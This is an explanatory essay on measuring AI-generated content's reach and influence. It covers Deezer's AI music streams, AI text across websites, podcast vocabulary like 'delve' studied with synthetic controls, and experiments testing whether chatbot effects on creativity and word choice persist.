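Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why their share is so low. Michigan Public (2025) reports that one purpose of removing them from playlists was to see how many people would find them unprompted. The result therefore shows how often listeners seek out AI music, not whether they like it or how often they would keep playing it if the service suggested it. New uploads also compete with decades of older songs. A fairer comparison would be with human-made tracks uploaded in the same week by unknown artists and also left out of recommendations.

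The trend in AI music's share of streams is also uncertain. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that the service was receiving almost 75,000 AI tracks a day in April 2026, and that AI music made up 1–3% of streams. These uploads have since grown by about a fifth and the stated range has stayed the same, but the share of streams could have tripled without leaving that range.

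A new Deezer setting may provide better evidence. Deezer (2025) commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, including 6,791 who stream music. Wendel reports that 45% of the streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to offer a switch that removes this music from search results. The proportion of users who turn it on will be a direct test of that wish, though a low figure would be hard to interpret because many people never change any settings.

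Upload volume, attention and influence are different quantities. Uploads mainly reflect how cheap tracks have become to make. Attention is the time people spend listening. Influence is the difference AI music makes to what people like, play or compose, and it need not be proportional to either. A café may play AI music all day without changing anyone's taste. A single AI demo could change hundreds of human songs if a successful producer imitates it. Measuring influence on composers would mean comparing the songs they write after hearing different amounts of AI music.

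The volume of AI text on the web also overstates how much of it people see. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes small firms and personal sites. If people did 80% of their reading in the first group and 20% in the second, 14.8% of the pages they read would contain AI text, well below the web-wide 24%. But links are only an indirect measure of readership, so a study of exposure would need to record which pages people open.

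### Words that spread after ChatGPT

Archives from before late 2022 are a comparison group that AI can't contaminate. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used them in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* to test whether people have started to talk like chatbots. They asked OpenAI's models to polish human texts and noted which words the models added most, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They searched for those words in 824,634 podcast episodes, a collection they have since extended to April 2026. They kept only unscripted conversation, because a script might contain text pasted from a chatbot.

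If a word was already becoming popular, a rise after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. For each word, the researchers therefore built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other words that had followed the same trend before the release and that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour. The blend estimates how common the word would have become without ChatGPT. If "delve" appears in 1.44% of episodes and the estimate from its blend is 1%, ChatGPT's estimated effect is a 44% increase.

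That was the estimate for science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls. When the researchers repeated the test with each of 28 earlier dates as the release date, the same words showed no such rise.

The use of "delve" then fell to 15% below its control. A fading novelty effect could explain this, but so could two other changes at about the same time. The press made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, which gave speakers a reason to avoid it, and newer models used it much less. Comparing words that models dropped without publicity with words that became notorious while models kept using them would help separate the effects of publicity and model changes. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls, so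 a researcher who tracked only "delve" would wrongly conclude that all of the influence had vanished.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted English, found a moderate rise in most AI-associated words but no significant rise in "delve". It also notes that many of these words were becoming more common before 2022, so chatbots may have amplified an existing trend. The synthetic controls account for steady earlier trends better than a simple before-and-after count does. Neither study can link speakers' vocabulary to their own use of AI, which would require following individuals for years and recording what they read and which chatbots they used.

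The baseline also becomes outdated. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have affected the comparison words, and argue that human language no longer develops independently of AI. The same problem affects estimates of how much text is AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often AI detectors wrongly flag human writing. If people now write more like chatbots, detectors will do so more often than they did on those pages. The researchers' statistical model allows error rates to change over time, but pages from before 2022 cannot be used to measure any later change.

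### Taking the AI away

If AI has changed how people work or speak, some of the change should remain when they no longer have access to it. Yakura and colleagues tested this with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 3% had noticed the pattern. Each player's synonym was chosen at random, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. However, a three-minute delay is too short to show a lasting change in language.

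Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, waited longer before their final test. They had 61 students do creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an object, every day for a week. Everyone worked unaided on the first and last days. In between, 31 had ChatGPT and 30 did not. The researchers invited all of them to do one more task unaided on day 30.

The paper concludes that creativity returned to its former level but ideas remained more alike. On day 30, the average similarity between ideas was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others, where 1 means identical in meaning. The groups had been almost equal at the start (0.35 and 0.36).

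Former ChatGPT users may not have fully returned to normal. On day 7, they still scored 4.6 points higher for novelty, with a 95% interval from about zero to 9. Their lead had been 25 points the day before, when they used ChatGPT, so between none and about a third of it could have remained. For day 30, the text reports no difference in novelty, but one of the paper's tables shows a significant advantage for the former users. The similarity finding comes from one task that day, with about 30 people per group, so a few students who thought alike could account for much of it.

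*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with a larger sample over a much shorter time. Its two experiments involved 1,100 people. In one, participants invented uses for three objects with a list of AI ideas, a list of AI strategies or no help. They then played a computer game for a minute and invented uses for a new object without help. Those who had seen strategies went on producing more similar ideas. But the AI drew all its strategies from one established brainstorming technique, so a teacher who handed out the same list might have had the same effect. A comparison group given strategies by a human coach would show whether AI adds any effect of its own.

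Removal tests also need a control group of people who never had the AI. In the week-long study, the ChatGPT users' novelty score doubled from 8.8 to 17.6 between their two unaided days, but the control group's score also rose, from 7.5 to 13.0.

Such a group will be hard to find outside a laboratory. Suppose a publisher pays a random half of its authors to give up AI for a year, and their prose stays as uniform as before. The AI may have changed their habits permanently, or they may be absorbing the same style from everything they read. Comparing their new prose with their earlier AI-assisted drafts and with current websites would give some evidence of which it is. If their prose has moved away from the drafts and towards the websites, what they read is the more likely cause.
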